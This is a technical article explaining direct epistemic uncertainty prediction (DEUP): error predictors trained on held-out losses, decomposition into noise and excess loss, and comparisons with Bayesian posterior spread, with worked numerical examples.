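# Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction: estimating a model's reducible error by learning to predict its excess loss

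## Reducible and irreducible error

Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP) is a machine-learning method for estimating how much of a model's error at a given input comes from lack of knowledge. It uses two models. The main predictor does the task of interest, such as forecasting a temperature or labelling an image. The error predictor learns to predict the main predictor's loss at a given input, using losses measured on data that the main predictor was not trained on. Some of the predicted loss is due to noise, which no model could remove. Subtracting an estimate of that noise leaves the loss that better knowledge would remove.

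Jain, Lahlou and colleagues introduced the method in *DEUP* (2021). Seven of the eight authors, including the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, worked at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. A revised version, with Salem Lahlou as first author, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023.

The method relies on an older distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance that more information could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a person about to flip a coin and a person who speaks no Swahili and has to say whether *kichwa* means head or tail. Both might put the odds at fifty-fifty, but the second person could look up the answer in a dictionary, and the first has nothing to consult. The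 difference matters little if both have to bet at once, but it matters if they can wait, decline to answer or look for more information.

### Definitions

Let x be an input and Y its outcome. The same input can come with different outcomes (two patients with identical records may fare differently), so Y follows a probability distribution P(Y | x). The main predictor f returns a prediction f(x), and a loss function l scores that prediction against the outcome, with higher numbers for worse predictions. The expected loss at a point is the average score over the outcomes that x can have:

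R(f, x) = E[ l(Y, f(x)) | x ]

The average is taken over outcomes at a single input. A test-set score also averages over inputs, so it can look good even when the model does badly in some region. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a medical test result is in her own case. She cannot learn this from the test's average reliability.

The Bayes predictor, f\*, is the best possible predictor: at every x it returns the prediction with the lowest expected loss there. It depends only on the true distribution and the choice of loss, so no learning algorithm enters into it. Its expected loss is the noise at x, and whatever the main predictor loses beyond that is the excess loss:

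A(x) = R(f\*, x)

excess loss = R(f, x) − A(x)

No prediction at x has a lower expected loss than the Bayes predictor's, so excess loss is never negative. Jain and colleagues use excess loss as their measure of epistemic uncertainty. The papers mostly call expected loss at a point "pointwise risk", noise "Bayes risk" and excess loss "excess risk".

Nobody can compute these quantities directly, because nobody knows P(Y | x). DEUP puts estimates in their place:

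u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

Here e(x) is the error predictor's estimate of the expected loss R(f, x), and a(x) estimates the noise term A(x). Because the error predictor fits observed losses under squared error, e(x) tends, with enough data, towards the average loss at each input, which is R(f, x). The noise estimate has to come from another source, such as repeated measurements at the same input. Errors in either estimate carry over into u(x), which can be negative even though the true excess loss cannot.

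### Squared loss

For numerical predictions the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Write μ for the true mean outcome at x and σ² for the variance of the outcomes around it. The difference Y − f is the sum of Y − μ and μ − f, and squaring that sum gives

(Y − f)² = (Y − μ)² + 2(Y − μ)(μ − f) + (μ − f)²

Now average over outcomes. The first term becomes the variance. The middle term vanishes, because Y − μ averages to zero and μ − f is a constant. What remains is

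R(f, x) = σ² + (f(x) − μ)²

The Bayes predictor is therefore the true mean, the noise is the variance of the outcomes, and the excess loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean.

Suppose the main predictor returns 10 for two inputs, A and B. At A, the outcome is 9 or 13 with equal chance, so the true mean is 11 and the variance is 4. At B, the outcome is 11 or 12 with equal chance, so the true mean is 11.5 and the variance is 0.25.

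| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 10 | 10 |
| True mean | 11 | 11.5 |
| Noise | 4 | 0.25 |
| Excess loss | 1 | 2.25 |
| Expected loss | 5 | 2.5 |

Calculating the error directly gives the same results. At A the squared error is 1 or 9, which averages to 5, and at B it is 1 or 4, which averages to 2.5.

Someone who ranks the inputs by expected loss will take the next batch of measurements at A, where that loss is twice as large. But perfect knowledge would reduce the expected loss only from 5 to 4 at A, compared with 2.5 to 0.25 at B, so ranking by excess loss puts B first. The two rankings would agree if the noise were the same at both inputs, because subtracting the same amount from both losses does not change their order.

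A single observed error cannot separate noise from excess loss. In the example, the squared error is 1 half the time at both A and B. Excess loss is also only an upper bound on how much the model could improve at a point by learning more about it. How much of that loss one more label would remove depends partly on how noisy the label is.

### Log loss

Many models output a probability for each possible outcome instead of a single number. The standard score is then the log loss, −log Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Its expected value under the true distribution P is the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting log P(y | x) inside the sum splits it in two:

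R(Q, x) = −Σ P(y | x) log Q(y | x) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) = −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x)

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y | x) log [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ]

The first term, H(P), is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is even to someone who knows that distribution. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the prediction, which is zero only when the two match. The Bayes predictor here is P, the noise is the entropy, and the excess loss is the KL divergence.

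A fifty-fifty forecast has an expected log loss of about 0.693 (using natural logarithms) for both the fair coin and the Swahili word. The coin's entropy is also 0.693, so all the loss is noise. The word has only one correct translation, so its entropy is zero and the whole 0.693 is excess. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the same forecast again has an expected loss of 0.693, of which 0.325 is noise and 0.368 is excess.

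The order of P and Q matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. With the true distribution first, excess loss grows without limit as the model's probability for an outcome that can happen approaches zero. A forecast of 99% heads for a fair coin has an excess loss of about 1.61, more than twice the noise.

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) derives the same split for every loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true distribution. The excess is always a Bregman divergence, one of a family of distance-like measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence. Its value still depends on the loss, so u(x) can be interpreted only together with the loss used to define it. For example, the paper also considers a loss that counts only wrong top guesses. Under that loss, a classifier that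 ranks the most likely class first has no excess loss, however poor its probabilities are.

### Noise depends on the inputs

Whether error is irreducible depends on which features describe the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the learner has only one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. With the second feature, the learner can reduce error that was previously irreducible.

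For example, suppose that the outcomes 9 and 13 at input A come from two suppliers and that x does not record the supplier. If we add the supplier to x, A splits into two inputs with one certain outcome each, and the noise at both is zero. The old prediction of 10 now has an excess loss of 1 at the first and 9 at the second, or 5 on average. Four-fifths of the expected loss used to be noise, and now all of it is reducible. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data.

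*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) accounts for this dependence by dividing the noise into specification uncertainty, which would disappear if someone clarified the intent behind the input, and a remainder that would stay. For DEUP, this means that e(x) and a(x) have to refer to the same description of the input, or their difference is not an excess loss.

### Two sources of excess loss

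A model can fall short of the Bayes predictor because it had too little data or imperfect training. It can also fall short because the learner only considers a limited class of models, straight lines for instance, and the Bayes predictor is not among them. That second situation is misspecification. To separate the two causes, let h be the model in the class with the lowest expected loss on average over inputs. Then

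R(f, x) − A(x) = [ R(f, x) − R(h, x) ] + [ R(h, x) − A(x) ]

The first bracket is the part due to limited data and training, and the second is the part due to the limited class. Suppose that at input B the best model in the class, h, predicts 11. Its expected loss there is 0.25 + 0.5² = 0.5. Limited data and training account for 2 of the main predictor's excess loss of 2.25, and the limited class accounts for the other 0.25. Neither part can be negative when averaged over inputs, but the data part can be negative at a single input, because h is the best model overall and may still do worse than f at some inputs.

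Different authors use "approximation" for different parts. Jain and colleagues follow Hüllermeier and Waegeman in calling the data part "approximation uncertainty" and the class part "model uncertainty". Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, give the terms from statistical learning theory, where the data part is the "estimation error" and the class part is the "approximation error". They also describe the usual trade-off, in which a larger class shrinks the class part but may enlarge the data part, because limited data make it harder to find the best model among more candidates.

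*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper that borrows DEUP's decomposition, argues that the class part is not epistemic, at least in the sense of "reducible". If the class is fixed and misspecified, excess loss stays above zero however much data is added. Jain and colleagues had a partial answer. The models that a neural network can reach in practice depend on the training procedure as well as the architecture, and therefore on the data. New examples in a region where the network is systematically wrong can change which functions it reaches, and so reduce the class part too.

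The objection holds for a linear model with fixed features, where labels collected because of error from the model class's limits are wasted. It is much weaker for large networks, and *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* acknowledges that their capacity is unlikely to be the limiting factor. The paper also notes that if this error were the same for every input, it would not change how the inputs are ranked. It could change the ranking if it varied between inputs.

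A flexible class does not remove systematic error either. Training on finite data needs regularisation, which favours simpler or smoother functions and can pull trained networks away from the truth in the same direction every time, even when the class contains the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call this estimation bias. In the two-part split above, it belongs to the data part.

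### Posteriors, Gaussian processes and ensembles

Most other methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among models that fit the data. Bayesian learning starts with a prior, which gives every model in the class a weight before any data arrive. It then multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to the observed data, and rescales the weights to form the posterior. If the posterior concentrates on a few similar models, little doubt remains about which model is right. A Gaussian process applies this approach to functions. Its prior treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, typically with similar values at nearby inputs, and an exact formula gives the posterior mean and variance at every x. For neural networks, the exact posterior is infeasible to compute, and a common substitute is an ensemble of several networks that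 differ in their random starting weights and in the randomness of training. The variance of their predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Such disagreement is called posterior spread, whichever method produces it. Kotelevskii and Panov list DEUP as one way to estimate excess loss, but they use posterior spread themselves, substituting the posterior for the unknown true distribution. Spread is attractive because it can be computed without held-out outcomes. But it measures how much the models differ from one another, rather than the distance between the prediction and the truth, which is what excess loss measures. Three networks that predict 9.9, 10 and 10.1 at input B hardly disagree, yet the excess loss of their average is still 2.25.

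## When to predict excess loss instead of measuring posterior spread

Jain and colleagues argue that posterior spread leaves out error from misspecification, and that almost every model used in practice is misspecified. If the model were correctly specified, there would be little reason to train an error predictor, because posterior spread would already equal the expected excess loss.

### Where the two measures agree

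Suppose that one model in the class gives the true mean outcome at every input, and that the posterior weights are the right probabilities for which model that is. The main predictor returns the posterior mean m(x), which is the weighted average of the models' predictions f_θ(x), where θ labels a model. If θ is the true model, the excess loss under squared loss is (m(x) − f_θ(x))². Nobody knows which model is true, but averaging over the posterior gives

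E[ (m(x) − f_θ(x))² ] = Var[ f_θ(x) ]

which is the posterior variance. For example, suppose that three equally probable models predict 9, 11 and 13. Their mean is 11, so the excess loss is 4, 0 or 4, and the average of 8/3 is also the variance of the three predictions. The equality holds only on average, since the actual excess loss is either 0 or 4. It also needs the truth to be among the three. If the true mean is 20, the excess loss is 81 and the variance is still 8/3.

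Under log loss, the same reasoning gives the mutual information between the model and the outcome. This is the average KL divergence from each model's forecast to the posterior's combined forecast.

*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) develops a general theory of this case. Minimum excess risk is the gap between the lowest expected loss achievable from the data and the lowest achievable when the model's parameters are known. Xu and Raginsky prove that it never rises as data accumulate, whatever the loss function. Under log loss, for smooth models with d parameters and n examples, it shrinks at least as fast as d/n. Jain and colleagues cite this result in favour of excess loss, because a measure of ignorance should shrink with evidence. But the proof assumes that the parameters come from the prior and the data from the resulting model, so it does not cover misspecified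 models, which are the reason for using DEUP.

Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022), in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*, extended the analysis to the approximate posteriors that neural networks need. The equality with posterior variance survives, but only if the approximate posterior and its models also generate the outcomes. With real outcomes, whose true mean is μ(x), they obtain

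E[ (f_θ(x) − μ(x))² ] = (m(x) − μ(x))² + Var[ f_θ(x) ]

The left side is the average excess loss of a single model drawn from the posterior. The variance is a lower bound on that average, which fits the common finding that spread underestimates error. The variance does not bound the excess loss of the mean prediction, (m(x) − μ(x))², which is what DEUP estimates when the main predictor outputs that mean. Futami and colleagues considered this term impractical as a measure of uncertainty because it depends on the unknown distribution of outcomes. DEUP is designed to learn it from held-out data.

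Posterior spread is the better choice when the model is correct and the posterior is exact. It needs no held-out data or separate noise estimate. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that, under these conditions, a model's own uncertainty is the best estimate of its expected loss when estimates are judged by squared error. They add that this estimate may be inaccurate if the model's assumptions are wrong.

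### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that y = x² with no noise, that inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and that the model class contains only straight lines a + bx. The best slope is E[x³]/E[x²], which is zero because positive and negative inputs cancel. The best intercept is E[x²] = 1/3. The best line is therefore the constant 1/3, and its excess loss at x is (x² − 1/3)².

A standard Bayesian linear regression with a weak prior has a posterior variance of about s²(1 + 3x²)/n, where s² is the estimated noise variance. The data have no noise, but the regression still estimates s² at 4/45, or about 0.089, because it treats the line's average squared error as noise.

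| | x = 0 | x = 0.577 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Best line | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Excess loss | 0.111 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Posterior variance, 100 examples | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.0036 |
| Posterior variance, 10,000 examples | 0.000009 | 0.000018 | 0.000036 |

The posterior variance at x = 0 and x = 1 is 125 times smaller than the excess loss with 100 examples, and 12,500 times smaller with 10,000. Rescaling the variance would not help, because it is higher at x = 0.577, where the line is exactly right, than at x = 0, where the line is wrong.

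A neural network's noise estimate can also include error from misfit. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a synthetic function that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left of its input range, and is simple but noisy on the right. Regularisation kept the networks from fitting the oscillations, so the ensemble's noise estimate on the left was far too high, while its spread stayed low. Someone relying on those estimates would conclude that more data could not help on the left, even though the networks still had the most to learn there.

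### Shared errors in Gaussian processes and ensembles

Jain and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Gaussian process fitted to points in [0, 0.5] and [1.5, 2]. In the gap between them, the true function lies well outside the posterior standard deviation band. When they add five points and refit, the standard deviation falls to almost zero everywhere and doesn't reflect how wrong the first fit was. They also train an error predictor to map the first fit's variance to its squared errors on held-out data. The predictor's estimates do identify the gap as a place to explore.

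This happens because, when the prior and noise level are fixed, a Gaussian process's variance depends on the locations of the training inputs but not on their outcomes. Five outcomes that contradict the prediction give the same variance as five that confirm it at the same inputs. Outcomes affect the variance only if someone uses them to adjust the prior, for example by allowing the function to vary over shorter distances. A prior that favoured rougher functions would have widened the band from the start. The illustration therefore shows the effect of a badly chosen prior on one function, not that Gaussian processes always fail this way.

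Member i of an ensemble predicts μ + b + ε_i, where μ is the correct prediction, b is an error that all members share, and ε_i is the member's deviation. Because b is the same for all members, the variance across them is the variance of the ε_i. Adding members makes the estimate of that variance more precise but cannot reveal b. Members typically have the same architecture, training data and regularisation, so we should expect a shared error.

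Spread can also mislead when the model is correctly specified. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analyses two extremes of training. If training leads every network to the same optimal forecast, the ensemble's disagreement goes to zero even when that forecast still misses something learnable. In an experiment, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value it was meant to estimate stayed constant. If the networks instead fit one dataset exactly and training leaves the rest undetermined, their disagreement is left over from the random starting weights and its size depends on a training setting, so it can be too large as well as too small.

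### Whether more data would remove the error

The straight line clearly illustrates the objection that error from a fixed model class is not reducible, and so not epistemic. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes two conventions. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the loss of the best model in the class, which would make the 4/9 at x = 1 aleatoric even though the data contain no noise. Others, following Hüllermeier and Waegeman, reply that switching to a better class can also reduce uncertainty, so the 4/9 is epistemic.

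The choice of label matters if a learner uses it to decide where to collect data. Suppose the learner always queries the point with the highest excess loss. It starts at x = 1 or x = −1, where the line is off by 2/3. If the fitting procedure keeps weighting inputs uniformly, the line stays at 1/3 and the learner queries those two points forever.

If the new labels join the training set, they raise the line until the error at x = 0 is as large as the error at x = ±1. The line settles at 1/2, and the learner keeps cycling among −1, 0 and 1. Averaged over uniform inputs, the excess loss rises from 4/45 to 7/60, so the extra labels make the model worse than random sampling would.

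Choosing points by posterior variance is even worse. For a straight line, this variance is always highest at an end of the range, so the labels collect at −1 and 1 and the line rises to 1.

| Rule for choosing points | Line after many labels | Average excess loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 1/3 | 0.089 | 0.444 |
| Highest excess loss | 1/2 | 0.117 | 0.25 |
| Highest posterior variance | 1 | 0.533 | 1 |

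The objection therefore holds for fixed, misspecified model classes, but it is not a reason to prefer posterior spread. As Jain and colleagues note, Box and Draper had found by 1959 that a model's bias matters at least as much as its variance when choosing where to take measurements.

Part of the dispute comes from treating "reducible" as a property of the error alone. Young gives an example without misspecification. An input X is either 0 or 1, and all the training data come from X = 0, where labels are fair coin flips. At X = 1, every label is the same, and a hidden coin flip decided in advance whether it is 0 or 1. Examples from X = 0 contain no information about that flip, so collecting more of them doesn't reduce the uncertainty at X = 1, but one label from X = 1 removes all of it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how data are collected. Similarly, in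 the straight-line example, more labels can't reduce the excess loss, but adding x² as a feature can.

Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic is too coarse, because researchers have used the two words for many quantities. In their account, the reducible part of a model's uncertainty is its present uncertainty minus what would remain after unlimited new data. Its size is undefined until someone specifies the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. In their terms, DEUP's epistemic uncertainty is a "discrepancy", the extra loss from acting on the model's forecast instead of the true distribution. Unlike uncertainty, which describes the model's own forecast, discrepancy measures performance against outside evidence. For the straight line, the reducible uncertainty shrinks to zero, but the discrepancy at x = 1 stays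 at 4/9.

"Excess loss" describes what DEUP estimates better than "epistemic uncertainty" does. A high u(x) indicates that the main predictor is wrong at x by more than the noise explains, but not whether the remedy is more data, a different model or longer training. The criticism doesn't weaken the case for using held-out data. Bickford Smith and colleagues themselves warn that uncertainty computed from a model alone is not a reliable guide to whether to trust that model.

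### The reply from effective capacity

Jain and colleagues replied that new data can change which functions a neural network reaches. They call the range of functions it can reach its "effective capacity". The prior, limited computing time and early stopping can all make this range narrower than what the architecture could represent.

Polynomials give a simple version of this. Suppose outcomes are x² plus noise with a variance of 4, and a learner uses a validation set to choose between a straight line and a parabola. Each fitted parameter adds roughly 4/n to the average excess loss, so the total is about 0.089 + 8/n for the line and 12/n for the parabola. The parabola has the lower total only with more than about 45 examples. More data can reduce this learner's error at x = 1, but with 30 examples its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of a learner restricted to lines.

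The reply therefore works if a better model is available and the training procedure will move to it as evidence accumulates. Both conditions are plausible for large networks. Jiménez and colleagues point out that many network types can approximate any function, which eliminates the error from the model class, and more data can usually reduce the remaining estimation bias. But the argument does not establish how fast excess loss will fall, or that labelling the points where it is highest is the quickest way to reduce it. A network with heavy fixed regularisation could also behave much like the straight line.

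A learner can check this by measuring whether excess loss in a region falls after new labels arrive there. If it doesn't, changing the model makes more sense than collecting more labels. Young uses a related idea in a statistical test for a significant fall in uncertainty as ordinary training data accumulate. The test found a fall in all ten runs of a case where such data could help, and in none of ten runs where they could not.

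### What the error predictor needs

With DEUP, the main model can be misspecified, but the error predictor still has to be well specified. In the straight-line example, an error predictor that could represent (x² − 1/3)² would learn the excess loss exactly, given enough held-out data. One restricted to straight lines would predict the average excess loss, 4/45, at every point, so it couldn't be used to rank points.

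If a more flexible model is available, it might be better to use it for the main task than to predict errors with it. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for classification with two outcomes. A probability forecast implies an estimate of its own loss. For example, a forecast of 0.3 implies an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The paper shows that an error predictor can improve on this estimate only if the forecasts are wrong on average for some group of inputs that the error predictor can help to identify. If the outcome actually occurs half the time in one group, the expected squared error of the 0.3 forecast is 0.29, and an error predictor that returns 0.29 provides enough information to correct the forecast to 0.5. In the paper's experiments, error predictors improved most on the implied estimate where the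 forecasts were most badly calibrated.

So when a classifier's owner can retrain it, a successful error predictor is also a reason to repair the classifier, and the error predictor has less to add after the repair. It remains useful when the classifier belongs to someone else or when the user has extra information. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere but also has its own doctors' notes. The result applies less directly to numerical predictions. An excess loss of 4/9 means that the line is off by 2/3, but it could be too high or too low.

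The same paper notes that a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome, so observed losses contain no information about whether the forecast is right. If a fair coin flip and a question with a certain but unknown answer both get a forecast of 0.5, the error predictor receives the same training values for both, and only the noise estimate can distinguish them.

Held-out data must also cover the inputs where error estimates are needed. In Young's example, an error predictor trained on held-out data from X = 0 has no basis for an estimate at X = 1, whereas a correct posterior gives a mutual information of 0.693 there, which equals the excess log loss of a fifty-fifty forecast. Posterior spread is therefore the better guide where held-out outcomes are missing and there is good reason to trust the prior. The two approaches can also be combined by using posterior spread as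 one of the error predictor's inputs.

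## Training an error predictor on held-out data

### The procedure

Jain and colleagues give a short procedure, their Algorithm 1, for a main predictor whose training set is fixed:

1. Train the main predictor f on the training set, then leave it unchanged.
2. For each held-out example (x, y), calculate the loss l(y, f(x)).
3. Train the error predictor e by least squares to predict these losses from the inputs x.
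4. Subtract the noise estimate: u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

Only step 2 needs the outcomes, so once both models are trained, u(x) can be calculated at any new input. The error predictor can be any regression model, and it can take the main predictor's output as an extra input. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) does this for a trained network whose internal layers can't be accessed. It trains an auxiliary model on a separate "probe" dataset, with both x and f(x) as inputs.

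The order of the steps matters because the error predictor learns the losses of one particular main predictor. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes that DEUP's decomposition concerns the risk of a single predictor, whereas posterior methods average over many. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) therefore runs one search to select the main network, then keeps that network fixed while a second search of 30 trials selects the error network by how well it predicts held-out losses. It also caps the predicted error at 50 times the variance of the outcomes.

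### Why least squares recovers expected loss

Let L be the loss observed at x, which varies with the outcome and has mean R(f, x). If the error predictor returns c at x, its own average squared error is

E[ (L − c)² ] = Var(L) + (R(f, x) − c)²

The first term does not depend on c, so the best choice is c = R(f, x). Other training objectives have other targets. For example, training the error predictor to minimise absolute error would recover the median loss. If the original model's errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, the median squared error is only about 0.45 times the mean.

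The variance term determines how many held-out examples the error predictor needs, though it does not change the target. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 4 and the prediction is off by 1. The squared error then has a mean of 5 and a variance of 48, so averaging n such losses gives a standard error of √(48/n). With 48 examples, the standard error is 1, as large as the excess loss. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 4,800 examples. Without noise, a single example would give the excess loss exactly. Jain and colleagues make the same point about a noisy version of their Gaussian-process illustration, where the error predictor needed more held-out data because the errors it learned from were noisy.

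### Why training-set errors understate it

Reusing the training set in step 2 would save data, but Jain and colleagues warn that it generally leads to underestimates. Linear regression shows how. Let w be the leverage of a training input, meaning the weight that its own outcome has in the fitted value there. If the model is correctly specified and the noise variance is σ², then

expected squared error on the training outcome = σ²(1 − w)

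expected squared error on a new outcome at the same input = σ²(1 + w)

The true excess loss is wσ², but subtracting the noise from the training error gives −wσ². The estimate has the right size and the wrong sign, so it ranks the inputs in exactly the reverse order. For a straight line fitted to ten evenly spaced inputs with a noise variance of 1, the numbers are:

| | End of the range | Middle of the range |
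|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 0.345 | 0.103 |
| Training error | 0.655 | 0.897 |
| Error on a new outcome | 1.345 | 1.103 |

If a neural network fits its training set perfectly, every training loss is zero, so an error predictor trained on those losses has nothing to learn from. The problem is much smaller for rigid models. For example, a straight line fitted to 10,000 points on a curve makes nearly the same errors on those points as on new ones.

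### Folds in place of a held-out set

If no examples can be held out, cross-validation can supply the losses. Jain and colleagues split the data into K equal parts, train a new copy of the main predictor on all but one part, and record its losses on the part left out. They repeat this with new random splits until the error predictor has enough examples. They train the final main predictor on all the data.

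The drawback is that the recorded losses come from predictors trained on less data than the final one. In a correctly specified linear model, average excess loss is roughly proportional to 1/n, so training on four-fifths of the data raises it by about a quarter and training on half roughly doubles it. Jain and colleagues trained on halves in their experiments on optimising unknown functions, where they had as few as six initial points. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure with a second split, which gave the error predictor four training examples for every initial point.

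The data split also determines which errors the error predictor learns about. In one experiment, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) had to reject pictures of unfamiliar things. Random folds would have contained only familiar classes, so Jain and colleagues trained on eight classes at a time and recorded losses on the other two. The target for an image from a held-out class was zero for every class, so any confident guess had a high loss. A full training run took 1.5 to 2 days on one graphics processor.

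When data arrive over time, the held-out examples should come from before the period of interest. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) applies DEUP to a model that ranks stocks, and fits the error predictor for each period only on losses from earlier periods. The paper also points out that, even with this precaution, a fixed error predictor cannot detect a new market regime that changes the errors without changing the inputs, because it learns the average loss over past regimes and gives the same output for the same input in every regime.

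### Errors or their logarithms

Jain and colleagues often train the error predictor on the logarithm of the error, because errors vary over several orders of magnitude. If the residual y − f(x) is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s², the squared error has a standard deviation of √2 s². In regions where the expected loss is 100 times larger, the training targets therefore have 10,000 times the variance, and points in those regions mostly determine a least-squares fit. The log squared error has a standard deviation of about 2.22 for any s, so all regions count equally in the fit.

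The cost appears when someone converts the result back. Write the residual as sZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Then

log (sZ)² = log s² + log Z²

E[ log Z² ] = −γ − log 2 ≈ −1.27

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Least squares recovers the mean of the logarithm, and exponentiating that mean gives

exp(log s² − 1.27) ≈ 0.28 s²

The result is only 28% of the true mean squared error. It is a geometric mean, which never exceeds the ordinary mean.

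If residuals have the same shape of distribution at every input, this factor is constant and inputs keep their ranking by expected loss. If the shape varies between inputs, the factor can vary too. At input A in the earlier example, the squared error is 1 or 9, so the geometric mean is 3, which is 0.6 of the ordinary mean. If the prediction at another input is always off by exactly 1, the factor is 1 and the geometric mean is also 1. That input would rank above one with Gaussian residuals and a mean squared error of 3, because the geometric mean there is only 0.84.

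Subtracting noise is a problem even when the factor is constant. With Gaussian residuals, 0.28 times the expected loss minus the noise is negative unless the excess loss is more than 2.56 times the noise. It can also reverse the order of two inputs:

| | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 1 |
| Excess loss | 3 | 1 |
| Expected loss | 7 | 2 |
| Exponentiated mean log error | 1.97 | 0.56 |
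| The same, minus noise | −2.03 | −0.44 |

C has three times the excess loss of D, but D gets the higher score. Jain and colleagues avoided this in the experiments where they used logarithms, because they subtracted nothing. The functions they optimised had no noise, and they ignored labelling noise in CIFAR-10. The scale could still matter for a rule that adds a standard deviation to a predicted value. Multiplying the squared error by 0.28 multiplies the standard deviation by 0.53, so such a rule would explore less than intended.

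One remedy is to multiply the exponentiated predictions by the average ratio of actual to predicted error on further held-out data, which works if the factor is constant. Another is to change the training objective. For a task that involved predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, Jain and colleagues used a Gaussian likelihood, which scores a predicted squared error v(x) by

½ log v(x) + (y − f(x))² / (2v(x))

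The average of this score is lowest when v(x) equals the expected squared error, even if the residuals are not Gaussian. If v(x) is k times too large, the average score rises by ½(log k + 1/k − 1), whether the errors are small or large. The score therefore has the main advantage of the logarithm without its bias, and is the better choice when noise has to be subtracted. The drug experiment used half of the training set to train both the prediction and v(x), and the other half to train only v(x), so that v(x) learned from errors on unseen examples.

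### Earlier loss predictors

The idea of training a model to predict another model's loss is older than DEUP. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, used it to choose which images people should label next. They attached a small module to a neural network. The module reads features from several of the network's hidden layers and outputs a predicted loss. The network and the module train together on the same labelled examples.

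They first trained the module with squared error, and it failed. The network's losses fall throughout training, so the module mostly followed the change in overall scale. They then switched to comparing pairs. If example i has a higher loss than example j, the module incurs a penalty of

max(0, 1 − (predicted loss of i − predicted loss of j))

Only the difference between the two predictions enters this formula, so the overall scale no longer matters.

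Yoo and Kweon started with 1,000 random labelled images and repeatedly added the 1,000 with the highest predicted loss. They compared this with choosing at random, with choosing the images where the network's forecast had the highest entropy, and with "core-set" sampling, which picks examples that cover the data well. The final scores were:

| | Predicted loss | Entropy | Core-set | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
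| CIFAR-10 classification (accuracy) | 91.0% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| Object detection (mean average precision) | 73.4% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Human pose estimation (correct keypoints) | 80.5% | 79.0% | 79.9% | 78.6% |

On test data, the module ordered pairs of examples correctly about 91% of the time for classification, 75% for pose estimation and 70% for detection. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020) later replaced the pairs with a ranking of whole batches.

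DEUP differs from Yoo and Kweon's method in three ways. First, it trains the error predictor on losses from unseen examples. Second, it predicts the size of the loss. Adding a constant to all of Yoo and Kweon's outputs would leave their training penalty unchanged, so noise cannot be meaningfully subtracted from those outputs. Third, DEUP subtracts noise, so it can pass over inputs where the loss is high but irreducible. Jain and colleagues criticise the earlier method for learning only from training-set errors. The test results show that a model can still learn a useful ranking from such errors, so the criticism applies more to the size of the estimates than to their order. DEUP also trains the two models separately, so the error predictor cannot reduce the main predictor's accuracy.

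### Whether loss minimisation can teach uncertainty

Other methods train a single network to output its own uncertainty. For a coin, the network would output a distribution Q over the possible probabilities θ of heads, and a wide Q would indicate that the network is uncertain about θ. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that the usual training objectives do not produce a Q that accurately represents this uncertainty.

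The simplest objective averages an ordinary loss over Q. Let y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let m be the mean of Q. Under squared loss,

E[ (θ − y)² ] = (m − y)² + Var(θ)

where the average and the variance are over Q. Any spread in Q only adds to the loss, so the best Q has none. After 6 heads in 10 tosses the network should report with complete certainty that θ is 0.6, exactly as it should after 6,000 heads in 10,000. Bengs and colleagues prove this for every convex loss.

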